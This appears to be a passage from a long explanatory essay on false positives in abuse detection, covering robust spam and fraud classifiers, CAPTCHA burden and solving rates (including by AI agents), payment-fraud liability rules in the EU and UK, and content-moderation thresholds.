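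A low false positive rate can also be misleading. On one general machine-learning benchmark, robust training cut the false positive rate of another tree model from 1.50% to 0.08%, but only because the model now rarely flagged anything. Its accuracy was 92%, while never flagging anything would have given about 90%. Dobriban and colleagues' theorem predicts this effect when classes are unequal in size.

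### Guarantees for every possible input

Testing a model against known attacks leaves open whether a new one would work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers that provably obey certain rules for every possible input. For a detector of Twitter accounts that post spam links, they used five:

- **Monotonicity:** Raising a chosen feature can move the score in only one direction. For example, gaining followers can never make an account look more suspicious, because fake accounts with many followers are expensive.
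- **Stability:** Changing a cheap feature, by any amount, can move the score by no more than a fixed limit.
- **High confidence:** If the classifier is very sure that an account is malicious, changing one cheap feature cannot clear it.
- **Redundancy:** To clear such an account, a spammer has to change cheap features from at least two separate groups.
- **Small neighbourhood:** Small changes to any of the features can move the score only by a limited amount.

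To enforce a rule, a program called a verifier searches for inputs that break it. If it finds any, the training algorithm adjusts the classifier so that those inputs no longer break the rule, and the verifier searches again. The process ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain. The account detectors took a median of 29 hours to train, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model.

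Enforcing all five rules reduced detection from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised the false positive rate only from 2.3% to 2.4%. The researchers had weighted the training data to keep the false positive rate near 2%, so the loss in accuracy was mostly missed spam. To restore 87% detection, an operator would have to lower the threshold and flag more legitimate accounts.

Making the same rule stricter can both lower detection and raise false positives. With a stability limit of 8, the detector caught 86.0% of spam accounts and flagged 2.1% of legitimate ones. Tightening the limit to 4 reduced detection to 83.5% and raised the false positive rate to 3.1%. Tightening it to 2 changed little, with 83.3% detection and a 2.9% false positive rate.

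One test covered cryptojacking, where websites secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Enforcing any one of four rules left detection at 100% and the false positive rate at 0.3%, the same as for the ordinary tree model. Enforcing all four kept detection at 100% but raised the false positive rate to 3.2%.

Some robustness guarantees barely raise false positives. On Twitter links, a standard tree model with a monotonicity rule caught 99.4% of spam and flagged 1.7% of harmless links, compared with 99.0% and 1.5% without the rule. Chen and colleagues chose the direction of each such rule from measurements of real spam, so an accurate model would mostly have learned the same patterns anyway.

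The researchers also showed that discarding every feature that spammers can easily fake can be a mistake, because these features still help detect spammers who haven't faked them. A link classifier without these features detected only 79.9% of spam. One that kept them under the high-confidence rule detected 97.6%, although its false positive rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model.

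### Fraud detectors that learned the disguise

On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, some sellers pay for fake purchases to push their products up the rankings. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (2019), Guo, Li and colleagues attacked the neural network that Taobao used to detect these purchases. The network uses data on how often the buyer has recently interacted with products in each category, for example by adding them to a shopping cart. About 67% of fraudulent purchases came with no such interactions in the past month, compared with 4% of honest ones. A lack of interactions is therefore a strong sign of fraud, but fraudsters can hide it by using a script to click on a few products.

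Adding up to 30 fake interactions to each fraudulent purchase reduced the detector's average precision, which is its precision averaged over every detection rate, from 0.892 to 0.238. Fraudulent purchases with some history had 377 interactions on average, and adding 20 more got 54% of these purchases past the detector.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the detector adversarially, disguising copies of the fraudulent purchases but leaving the honest ones unchanged. Its average precision was 0.89 on unaltered data and at least 0.859 under every attack they tried. Taobao has used this training process since its Double 11 shopping festival in November 2018.

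The study doesn't report a false positive rate, but average precision gives some indication of it. The test data contained about 30 honest purchases for each fraudulent one, so a threshold with 80% precision and 80% detection would have a false positive rate of about 0.7%. Average precision hardly changed, so false positives probably changed little overall, although they could have risen at the threshold Taobao uses.

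Taobao's detector also had evidence that a clicking script cannot easily change, such as prices and a suspicion score based on past transactions. Adversarial training probably made it rely more on this evidence when the browsing history looked normal. But the attacks in the study only added interactions, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it would catch fraudsters who use other methods.

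*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (2026), by Tan, Zhao and colleagues, addresses fraudsters who can change features by any amount, as long as the fraud remains profitable. It models the contest as a game in which the fraudster pays to falsify certain features and the detector chooses at random which features to use. Money spent on falsifying an unused feature is wasted, so the detector can make fraud less profitable by more often using features that are expensive to falsify.

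Security experts at a large online payment company set the profit from a successful evasion at $100 and estimated the cost of falsifying a feature at $81, $72.25 or $42.25, depending on the feature. The solution to the game was to use these features with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 65%, respectively. Each probability is the square root of the ratio of cost to profit.

Ignoring features also discards useful evidence about transactions that nobody has falsified, so the system runs a second model that always uses every feature. If the two models' scores differ widely, the system treats the transaction as falsified and uses the score from the model with randomly chosen features. Otherwise it uses the second model's score.

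Tan and colleagues trained the system on the company's transactions from October and November 2022 and tested it on those from December 2022 and January 2023. In January, fraudsters found weaknesses in the company's existing detector, and its loss rate doubled. Over the test period, the new system raised the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 0.550 to 0.683 with one type of model and from 0.534 to 0.666 with another.

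A higher F1 score doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. A detector that catches 39.6% of fraud with 90% precision has an F1 score of 0.55 and produces about four false positives for every 100 frauds. One that catches 68.3% with 68.3% precision has a higher F1 score, 0.683, but produces about 32. The area under the trade-off curve is better evidence. It equals the chance that a random fraudulent payment scores higher than a random honest one. The area rose from 0.751 to 0.790 and from 0.780 to 0.808, so the system got better at separating fraud from honest payments, on average over all thresholds.

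The improvement came with a small drop in F1 score when nobody was attacking, from 0.830 to 0.801 on a public dataset of unaltered transactions. Four forms of adversarial training borrowed from image recognition did much worse, scoring between 0.52 and 0.61. On the company's real payments, one of the four raised the F1 score slightly, to 0.583, and the other three, including TRADES, lowered it.

Adversarial training worked at Taobao but did badly here, probably because Taobao's researchers altered purchases the way fraudsters' scripts do, by adding a limited number of interactions. The methods used here came from image recognition and allow small changes to any feature, however hard that feature is to fake. They made the model insensitive to differences that fraudsters may never have tried to hide, and left it vulnerable to larger changes.

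### CAPTCHAs: harder for people, easier for bots

A CAPTCHA is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. A person who fails it is a false positive, and a person who passes has still spent time on it. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of types found on popular websites and compared the results with published results for bots.

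| Puzzle | Time, people | Accuracy, people | Time, bots | Accuracy, bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA (images) | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha (images) | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

For distorted text, the human figures measure how often participants agreed on an answer, and ignoring capitalization raises them to between 73% and 93%. The bot figures come from separate experiments over several years, so the comparison is rough.

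Making CAPTCHAs harder usually made people do worse. People failed 18.6% of hCaptcha's puzzles on the easy setting and 29.4% on the difficult one. Covering parts of distorted letters and adding another character reduced agreement from 93% to 73% when capitalization was ignored. But Google's difficulty setting made almost no difference to accuracy on its image puzzles.

If bots do solve 98% of hCaptcha's puzzles, the puzzle alone would distinguish them from people less well than random guessing, because it would stop about 2% of bots and at least 19% of people. Making it harder would help only if bots' failure rate rose more than people's. Operators can add other signals, such as how a visitor moves the mouse, but those signals, not the puzzle, would then distinguish bots from people.

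CAPTCHAs also drive people away, and a site that counts only failed puzzles will miss everyone who gave up. Of 574 people who started a follow-up experiment, 174 quit. Among those asked to create accounts for the lower payment, 45% quit, and doubling the payment reduced this to 28%. Participants had to solve ten CAPTCHAs, far more than most websites ask for, so these rates don't apply directly to customers.

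Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, measured the burden on users of a working website. For 13 months, the University of California, Irvine, used reCAPTCHA v2 on a page where more than 3,600 people created accounts or reset passwords. Visitors first tick a box while reCAPTCHA analyses their behaviour, and they get image puzzles if that behaviour looks suspicious.

Users had already logged in to the university's network, so they were almost certainly human. Even on the easiest setting, the system sent about 20% of sessions to image puzzles. Those sessions took users an average of 10.3 seconds, compared with 1.85 seconds when ticking the box was enough. Only 19 of 9,538 sessions failed. The false positive rate is about 20% if an unnecessary puzzle counts as a false positive, and 0.2% if only a failed session does.

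First-year students appeared to get image puzzles in 38% of sessions, compared with 13% for final-year students. The researchers inferred this from solving times because they could not see directly who got a puzzle, so some of the first-years counted may only have been slow to tick the box.

General-purpose AI models have weakened CAPTCHAs further. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every AI agent tested did far worse. In *COGNITION* (December 2025), models solved an average of 42.3% of CAPTCHAs on the first try, without specially written prompts. Bots can usually try again, and a bot with a 60% chance of solving each puzzle has about a 94% chance of solving at least one of three.

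In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten types of interactive puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 70.4% overall when the web pages also contained distractions. It solved every puzzle of five types but only 22% to 38% of three others. These results are from June 2026, so current agents may well do better. A website could switch to the puzzles that agents still fail, but it would need to check how many people fail them too. Attackers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, and no puzzle can distinguish those people from customers.

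### More information or just more strictness

These cases differ in whether the defender gained information about who was abusive. RETVec recovered words that spammers had disguised. Taobao's detector was trained on realistic examples of disguised fraud, and the payment company's system used expert knowledge of what fraudsters could afford to fake. A harder CAPTCHA only requires more effort from everyone, and a tighter stability limit makes a classifier less sensitive to evidence that was often useful.

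The Twitter trees fall in between. Using information about spammers' costs halved the false positives compared with the method that lacked it, but M6 still had three times as many as the ordinary model. With this information, a classifier can rely less on the features spammers can fake, but it doesn't gain other features to use instead, so it does worse on spammers who haven't faked them.

An operator can check which kind of change it has made by holding the false positive rate fixed and comparing detection before and after, both on ordinary traffic and on traffic from abusers who have had time to adapt. If detection rises on both, the classifier is making better use of evidence. If it rises only on the adapted traffic, the added protection may or may not justify its drawbacks, depending on how many abusers adapt. If it rises on neither, the change has only made the system stricter.

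## What each error costs and who pays: declined, checked and delayed payments

Payment firms set their thresholds according to the losses they bear, which depend on who is liable. In a fraudulent purchase, the shop may lose its goods, the card issuer its money or the cardholder their savings. When a legitimate purchase is refused, the shop loses a sale, the issuer loses a small fee and the customer faces some delay and embarrassment. If a law or contract shifts fraud losses to another party, the same classifier can refuse far more or far fewer legitimate payments.

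### How liability moves the threshold

Suppose a shop buys goods for €80 and sells them online for €100. The card issuer, usually the buyer's bank, keeps a 1.75% fee and passes on the remaining €98.25, so the shop makes €18.25.

If the shop is liable for fraud, a fraudulent order costs it €80 in goods. Under the cost rule, it should refuse an order when the chance of fraud exceeds 18.25/98.25, or 18.6%. If the issuer is liable instead, the shop gets paid either way and has no financial reason to refuse an order. The issuer loses €98.25 on a fraudulent order and earns €1.75 on an honest one, so it should refuse any payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 1.75%.

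A bank usually earns nothing from sending a transfer. Suppose wrongly stopping a £1,000 transfer costs the bank £5 in staff time and annoyance, while letting a £1,000 scam through costs it £20 in complaints and lost goodwill. If the law also makes the bank refund half the customer's loss, the missed scam costs it £520.

| Payment | Who decides | Who bears the fraud | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false positive | Threshold |
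|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 purchase | Shop | Shop | €80 | €18.25 | 18.6% |
| €100 purchase | Issuer | Issuer | €98.25 | €1.75 | 1.75% |
| €100 purchase | One firm that owns both | That firm | €80 | €20 | 20% |
| £1,000 transfer | Sending bank | Customer | £20 | £5 | 20% |
| £1,000 transfer | Sending bank | Sending bank pays half | £520 | £5 | 0.95% |

The issuer's threshold is so much lower than a liable shop's because the issuer doesn't bear the shop's lost profit. A firm that owned both would refuse payments about as rarely as a liable shop. But issuers do lose some customers by refusing their payments. If one wrongly refused customer in 50 gives up a card worth €250 to the issuer, each false positive costs the issuer another €5 on average, and its threshold rises to 6.4%.

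In Europe, who bears fraud losses depends heavily on the type of payment. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses data from payment providers, found that customers bore about 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024 but about 85% from fraudulent credit transfers. In Ireland, providers covered over 80% of card losses, while customers bore about 77% of transfer losses. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that across all payment types, customers of Irish providers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost in 2025.

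One likely reason for the gap is that many banks hold customers responsible for any transfer they approved, even if a fraudster tricked them into it. These banks gain much less from stopping a scam than from stopping a thief with a stolen card number.

### Counting the honest payments that firms refuse

Firms learn of missed fraud when the cardholder complains, but when they refuse a payment, they don't see whether it would have turned out to be fraudulent. Firms can ask refused customers whether the payment was theirs, or run old payments through a new model and compare its flags with later fraud reports. Letting a random sample of flagged payments through would show more reliably how many are legitimate, but it would also let some fraud through.

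The best-known estimate comes from the research company Javelin, which in 2015 put wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. Companies that sell fraud software have an interest in such comparisons, and this one compares the full price of the blocked purchases with money that was actually lost. If half of those purchases went through on a second try, card issuers charging a 1.75% fee would have lost about $1 billion on the rest, and shops with a 20% profit margin would have lost about $12 billion. The shops' loss is still more than the fraud, but far less than thirteen times as much. These estimates leave out later sales, though, and Javelin found that 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a declined payment.

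*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) offers firmer evidence. It compared the Spanish bank BBVA's existing detector with a new one on 1.85 million past transactions. The existing detector used only details of the current payment. The new one also used the card's history, which a thief with a stolen card number can't change. This history included the card's average purchase, the number of countries it had been used in and the usual time between payments.

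The researchers assumed that the bank refunds all missed fraud, that half of wrongly refused purchases never go through on the same card, and that the bank loses its 1.75% fee on that half.

| Detector | Honest payments flagged | Frauds missed | Cost of false positives | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 289,124 | 4,741 | €319,000 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New, same threshold for all amounts | 53,592 | 5,247 | €39,000 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
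| New, threshold adjusted for amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €184,000 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

At first the new detector cut false positives by 81% but still cost the bank more, because it missed a few hundred more frauds, some of them expensive. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount before applying the threshold. False positives rose again but were still 54% below the existing system's, and the total cost fell by about €190,000. Updating the history only every 35 days left precision unchanged but reduced the savings by about €67,000.

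These results come from cards with at least one fraudulent payment. About 2.3% of the payments on these cards were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.014% in the bank's full records, so both detectors would have much lower precision on ordinary traffic. The researchers hadn't yet tried the new detector on live payments, where fraudsters could respond to it.

In the study, the existing detector's false positives cost the bank €319,000, which corresponds to about €36.5 million in refused purchases under the same assumptions. If shops lost half of those sales and had a 20% margin, they would have lost about €3.7 million in profit, more than eleven times the bank's own cost.

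In their official statistics, the EBA and ECB break fraud down by payment type, country, method and who bore the loss, but no chapter of their report covers honest payments that providers refused.

### Between approval and refusal

A firm that suspects a payment is fraudulent can show the customer a warning, ask for a one-time code, call them or hold the payment while staff investigate. These checks bother honest customers less than a refusal does, but they let some fraud through.

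Let *k* be the average cost of checking an honest payment, including purchases that customers abandon, and let *s* be the share of fraud that the check stops. As before, *L* is the cost of a miss and *c* the cost of a wrong refusal. The firm should:

- check rather than approve when *p* > *k* / (*s* × *L* + *k*)
- refuse rather than check when *p* > (*c* − *k*) / ((1 − *s*) × *L* + *c* − *k*)

With *L* = 100 and *c* = 10, the threshold for refusal was about 9%. If the firm can also use a check that costs 1 and stops 90% of fraud, it should approve payments with a fraud probability below 1.1%, check those between 1.1% and 47%, and refuse only those above 47%. Many customers who would have been refused now just enter a code, but so must others whose payments would have gone through without one. Refusals fall, but the total number of customers refused or checked rises, so the firm can truthfully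 report either less friction or more, depending on which it counts.

The check is only worth having if *s* is greater than *k*/*c*. If the check stopped only 10% of fraud in this example, both thresholds would be 9% and no payments would be checked. A one-time code works well against someone with a stolen card number but poorly against a scam, because the victim is the real customer and will enter the code. To stop a scam, the bank has to change the customer's mind, which may take a conversation or some time to think.

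### Europe's rule on strong authentication

Since 2019, EU law has required strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The customer has to provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, this generates an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee.

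Lawmakers didn't want this check on every payment, so a provider works through several steps:

1. It establishes whether the rule applies. Telephone orders fall outside it, as do later payments that a shop initiates under an agreement the customer has already authenticated. It may also not apply if one of the two providers is outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.
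2. It looks for a simple exemption, for example for small contactless payments, parking machines, repeated payments or payees that the customer has marked as trusted.
3. For a remote payment of up to €500, it can use transaction risk analysis. The provider scores the payment in real time, looking for signs such as an unusual location or a known fraud pattern. It may skip authentication if the risk looks low and its own fraud rate is within the limit for that amount.
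4. If no exemption applies, the customer authenticates.

An annex to the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets the limits on the provider's fraud rate:

| Payment of up to | Remote card payments | Remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, authenticated or not, over a quarter. A provider whose card fraud rate is 0.05% can exempt low-risk card payments of up to €250. At 0.07% it can exempt them only up to €100, and at 0.14% it cannot exempt them at all. A provider whose fraud rate exceeds the limit for a payment size two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption for payments of that size.

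A provider with a low fraud rate can therefore exempt more payments from authentication. If it exempts too many risky payments, its fraud rate rises and it loses that right. It also bears the loss when an unauthenticated payment is unauthorised, so it has reason to be careful well before it reaches the limit. But the limits apply only to fraud, so a provider that keeps its rate down by refusing many honest payments qualifies just as easily as one with an excellent classifier.

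### Fraud with and without authentication

Payment fraud across the EEA totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before, according to the EBA and ECB. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion, or about 0.001% of the value transferred, and cards for €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value paid.

Only 40% of electronic card payments used strong authentication, mainly because contactless payments in shops usually don't need it. Contactless payments tend to be small, so authenticated payments made up 64% of the total value. About 29% of remote card payments made without strong authentication used the risk-analysis exemption. Providers rarely used this exemption for credit transfers, which the EBA and ECB think may reflect a preference for security over convenience.

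For card payments within the EEA, the fraud rate without authentication was twice the rate with it. When the other provider was outside the EEA, the rate without it was three times as high by value. Payments exempted through risk analysis had a fraud rate of 0.08% in the second half of 2024, lower than small remote payments (0.11%) or payments that merchants initiated (0.12%), so the scoring probably picks out safer payments. Their rate was still well above the overall card rate of 0.033%, although that average includes payments in shops, where there is less fraud.

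Providers choose which payments to authenticate, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of authentication. Authenticated credit transfers even have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. Providers tend to authenticate large or risky transfers and exempt safe ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. Fraudsters have also shifted to tricking customers into approving transfers themselves, and this accounted for more than half of transfer fraud by value.

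There is less evidence on how many purchases authentication prevents. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, gives one figure for open banking, in which a customer pays a shop straight from a bank account through another company's app. When one bank started asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant this way, the share of payments completed fell by about 10 percentage points.

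Applying this check to everyone would be expensive. If one in ten buyers gives up on a €100 purchase that would have earned the shop and the issuer a combined €20, the check costs €2 per honest payment. Even if it stopped all fraud, it would pay for itself only where the chance of fraud exceeded about 2.4%, many times the average rate. The true cost is probably lower because some of those buyers will have paid another way. The one-in-ten figure also comes from a single company that had reason to complain about the check.

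### The UK makes banks refund scam victims

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as a seller, a romantic partner or the victim's bank. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Many large banks joined a voluntary refund scheme in 2019, and its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms.

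Since 7 October 2024, a fraud victim's bank has had to refund the victim for most transfers between UK accounts, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct £100, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. A bank can refuse if the customer took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable.

The rule made many firms liable for losses they had previously left to customers, so it is a fairly direct test of whether liability changes their behaviour. Frontier Economics found the biggest changes where liability had increased most, which was at firms outside the voluntary scheme and in checks on incoming money. One firm outside the scheme called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new models, warnings and a system for holding risky payments. It reported losses about 50% lower than it had forecast. Banks that already gave refunds mostly described improvements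 to existing controls. The new liability for incoming payments did lead some of them to look harder for mule accounts, which fraudsters use to receive and pass on stolen money.

The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher share, 88% or £316 million over 18 months, because it leaves out claims that don't qualify, such as disputes over faulty goods.

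The policy applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that scams fell most at the firms that started with the most, which had the strongest incentives and the most room to improve. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the accounts of what firms changed and why.

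The evaluation counted only losses that victims reported within six months. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that this undercounts romance and investment scams, because victims can take months or years to realise what has happened. Since the evaluation applied the same cut-off before and after the change, the fall in quickly reported scams is probably real. But if fraudsters have moved to scams that victims take longer to notice, the overall fall is smaller than 21%.

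Scams may also have moved abroad. Losses from international scams, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the policy had caused the whole increase in international scams, that benefit would disappear. Frontier Economics still considers its estimate conservative, because scams might well have grown without the policy and the estimate doesn't count victims' distress.

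The Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious under compulsory refunds, as critics often worry they will. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is a rough measure of carelessness because it also reflects how strict each bank is. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims on this ground, while others never did.

### The power to delay a payment

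UK banks used to have until the end of the next business day to process or refuse a payment, as Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud* explains. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days to investigate it. Refusing a payment may not protect a customer who trusts the fraudster, because they can pay from another bank, but a delay gives staff time to talk to them.

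The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) allows a bank to delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment justifies some questions but isn't enough to justify a delay. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs, and it must release or refuse the payment as soon as it has its answer.

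A bank that delays an honest payment owes the customer only the interest and charges that result directly, such as a late fee on a credit card bill, and not compensation for a missed investment or other lost opportunities. Interest on £1,000 for four days at 5% a year is about 55 pence, whereas the sending bank's half of a refund would be £500. If those were its only costs, a bank would save money by holding any £1,000 transfer with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a scam. Staff time and the fear of losing customers raise that figure, but the legal test still matters because the financial penalty for a wrong delay is small.

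In the consultation on the guidance, some firms asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to keep a list of specific warning signs, so that banks would not delay legitimate payments too readily. Others argued that fraudsters' methods change too fast for a fixed list and that banks might feel obliged to hold every payment that matched it. The FCA dropped the list and left banks to judge when to delay a payment.

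Nobody has published good figures on how banks have used their power to hold payments. Frontier Economics could not get comparable data from firms on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments at first but now stops fewer genuine ones. Use of the UK's main instant transfer system grew by 12% in the first year after the refund rule, so the extra checks have not visibly driven people away.

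The estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million leaves out the harm to honest customers. If each wrongly held payment causes £10 worth of lost time and worry, 1.7 million to 2.9 million such payments a year would cancel out the benefit. The harm is likely to be greater for businesses, which may miss a payroll or a property purchase.

### Instant payments and new EU rules

The EU has made it harder for banks to delay payments. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant euro transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*, a bank that flags an instant payment must clear or reject it automatically because there is no time for a person to review it.

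In the three-option example, payments with a 1.1% to 47% chance of fraud were worth checking. If the only check is a hold, the bank goes back to a single threshold of 9%. It then approves a payment with a 5% chance of fraud and refuses one with a 20% chance, though checking both would have been better. The bank can still warn the customer before they confirm the payment, and it must tell them if the payee's name doesn't match the account number. These checks help more when a fraudster has swapped the account details on an invoice than when the victim believes the fraudster's whole story.

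EU negotiators also reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation. It would entitle customers to a full refund if they fell for someone posing as their bank, provided they told the bank and the police. Banks would also be liable for losses if they failed to have proper fraud prevention in place. The refund right is narrower than the UK's, which also covers romance, investment and purchase scams, but it would give banks a reason to stop more transfers too. Because they have only ten seconds to decide, banks might mainly refuse suspicious transfers.

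### Frozen accounts

Some errors affect far more than one payment. Banks looking for mule accounts have frozen or closed customers' accounts, and a consumer organisation told Frontier Economics about one victim who had very limited mobility and depended on online banking. In another case, a bank locked a customer out of online banking after a £13 payment. Consumer groups fear "debanking", where banks drop customers they can't easily tell apart from fraudsters. A person without a working account may be unable to pay rent or receive wages, so that error can cost far more than the £5 or £10 that is a reasonable estimate for a delayed purchase.

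People also complain that they get no explanation. A bank that delays a payment normally has to give its reasons, but not if its enquiries lead it to suspect the customer. The exception makes sense for a real fraudster, who could use the explanation to avoid the next check, but an innocent customer under suspicion gets no explanation either and so can't easily correct the mistake.

Banks reply that they aim their checks at risky payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and at customers who seem vulnerable to scams. Some say customers who were annoyed at first later thanked them for stepping in. Several large banks also said their existing controls managed fraud risk, so they did not expect the new rules to make accounts harder to get or keep. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about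 delays.

Frontier Economics concluded that the risk of debanking was limited, but it based this largely on what the banks said. Complaint numbers leave out people who don't know they can complain or have more urgent problems. A count of the accounts that banks froze and later cleared would be much better evidence. For delayed payments, some respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation had similarly asked that banks be required to report their delays for each type of banking channel.

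## How much to remove automatically: content moderation

Unlike a bank, which can estimate what a missed fraud will cost it, a social platform has no such figure for a death threat it fails to remove, and most of the harm falls on a user rather than the company. Platforms therefore set their thresholds by judgement, separately for each type of harm. YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have both changed theirs sharply since 2020 and published some figures from before and after the changes.

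### Remove, review or leave alone

A typical system removes a post automatically if its score is very high, sends it to a human reviewer if the score is in a middle range, and does nothing if the score is low. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer.

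The edges of the bands depend on the harm. Under the cost rule, if missing a violation is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly removing a post, as it might be for images of child abuse, the platform should remove anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules. If missing a crude insult is only a quarter as bad as wrongly removing a post, the platform should remove the post only when it is at least 80% sure.

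*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) sets a separate threshold for each policy and uses these thresholds in two ways. Posts that users have reported are likely to be harmful, so the system either removes them automatically or sends them to a moderator. There are far too many new posts for moderators to read, so the system identifies those that are safe enough to skip.

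Human review is similar to a bank's extra check on a doubtful payment, but the number of reviewers limits how many posts can be checked. Suppose 100,000 posts a day fall in the middle band and reviewers can read 20,000. The platform has to narrow the band, either by leaving more posts up unread or by taking more down unread. *QUEST* (2021) accounts for this limit by using simulated review queues to choose thresholds for each market and queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which summarises Meta's published methods, describes queues that rank posts by how many views they will probably get, how severe the violation looks and how long the review will take. A threat that only a few people will see may therefore wait behind a milder post that is spreading fast.

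### What prevalence and appeals miss

Platforms used to advertise their proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before anyone reported it. Facebook's rate for hate speech passed 97%, but the rate doesn't measure what the company missed, as Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges. Meta prefers prevalence, the share of all content views that are of violating content. If people view posts a million times and 700 of those views are of bullying, the prevalence of bullying is 0.07%.

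A platform estimates prevalence by sampling views and having people or software label what was on the screen. User reports can't replace this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) points out that some users don't report content they went looking for, and that rare harms produce too few reports to track. Rare harms also require large samples. With simple random sampling, a platform would need to label about 1.2 million views from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 0.07% to 0.08%. It can label fewer if it samples suspicious content more heavily and corrects for that afterwards.

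Prevalence doesn't count false positives, so a platform that deleted every post would have a prevalence of zero. It also gives every view the same weight, whether the viewer is the target of an insult or a stranger scrolling past. Prevalence depends on the platform's rules too, so it falls when a platform permits an insult it used to ban, even if people post the same things as before.

The appeal reversal rate is the share of appealed removals that the platform overturns. Although it is easy to compute, it is hard to interpret because most people never appeal, and those who do are more likely to have had their content removed by mistake. It also leaves out mistakes that the person reviewing the appeal doesn't recognise.

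Precision is a better measure of wrongful removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates it by relabeling samples of removed content, sometimes with two people and a third to settle disagreements. But a platform's overall precision mostly reflects the type of content it removes most. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter and on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%.

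### How evasion makes rules broader

People who sell drugs or post abuse use code words, emoji and slang to avoid filters. Suppose drug sellers adopt an emoji that appears in 20,000 posts a day, 1,000 of which are theirs. A rule that removes every post with the emoji catches all 1,000 but has a precision of 5%. The sellers then switch to another emoji. If nobody withdraws the first rule, almost all the posts it removes from then on come from legitimate users.

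A model that reads the whole post can do better. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) claims that the company's newer systems understand coded language and regional slang. It reports that a system for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If that result holds on live traffic, the system improves the trade-off curve.

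Altered copies of banned files create a similar problem. Meta illustrated it in 2022 with three images. The first is a false headline about public health, and the second is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third looks almost the same as the first, but two changed words make the headline true. A program that matches only close copies misses the screenshot, while one that allows enough difference to catch it also removes the true headline.

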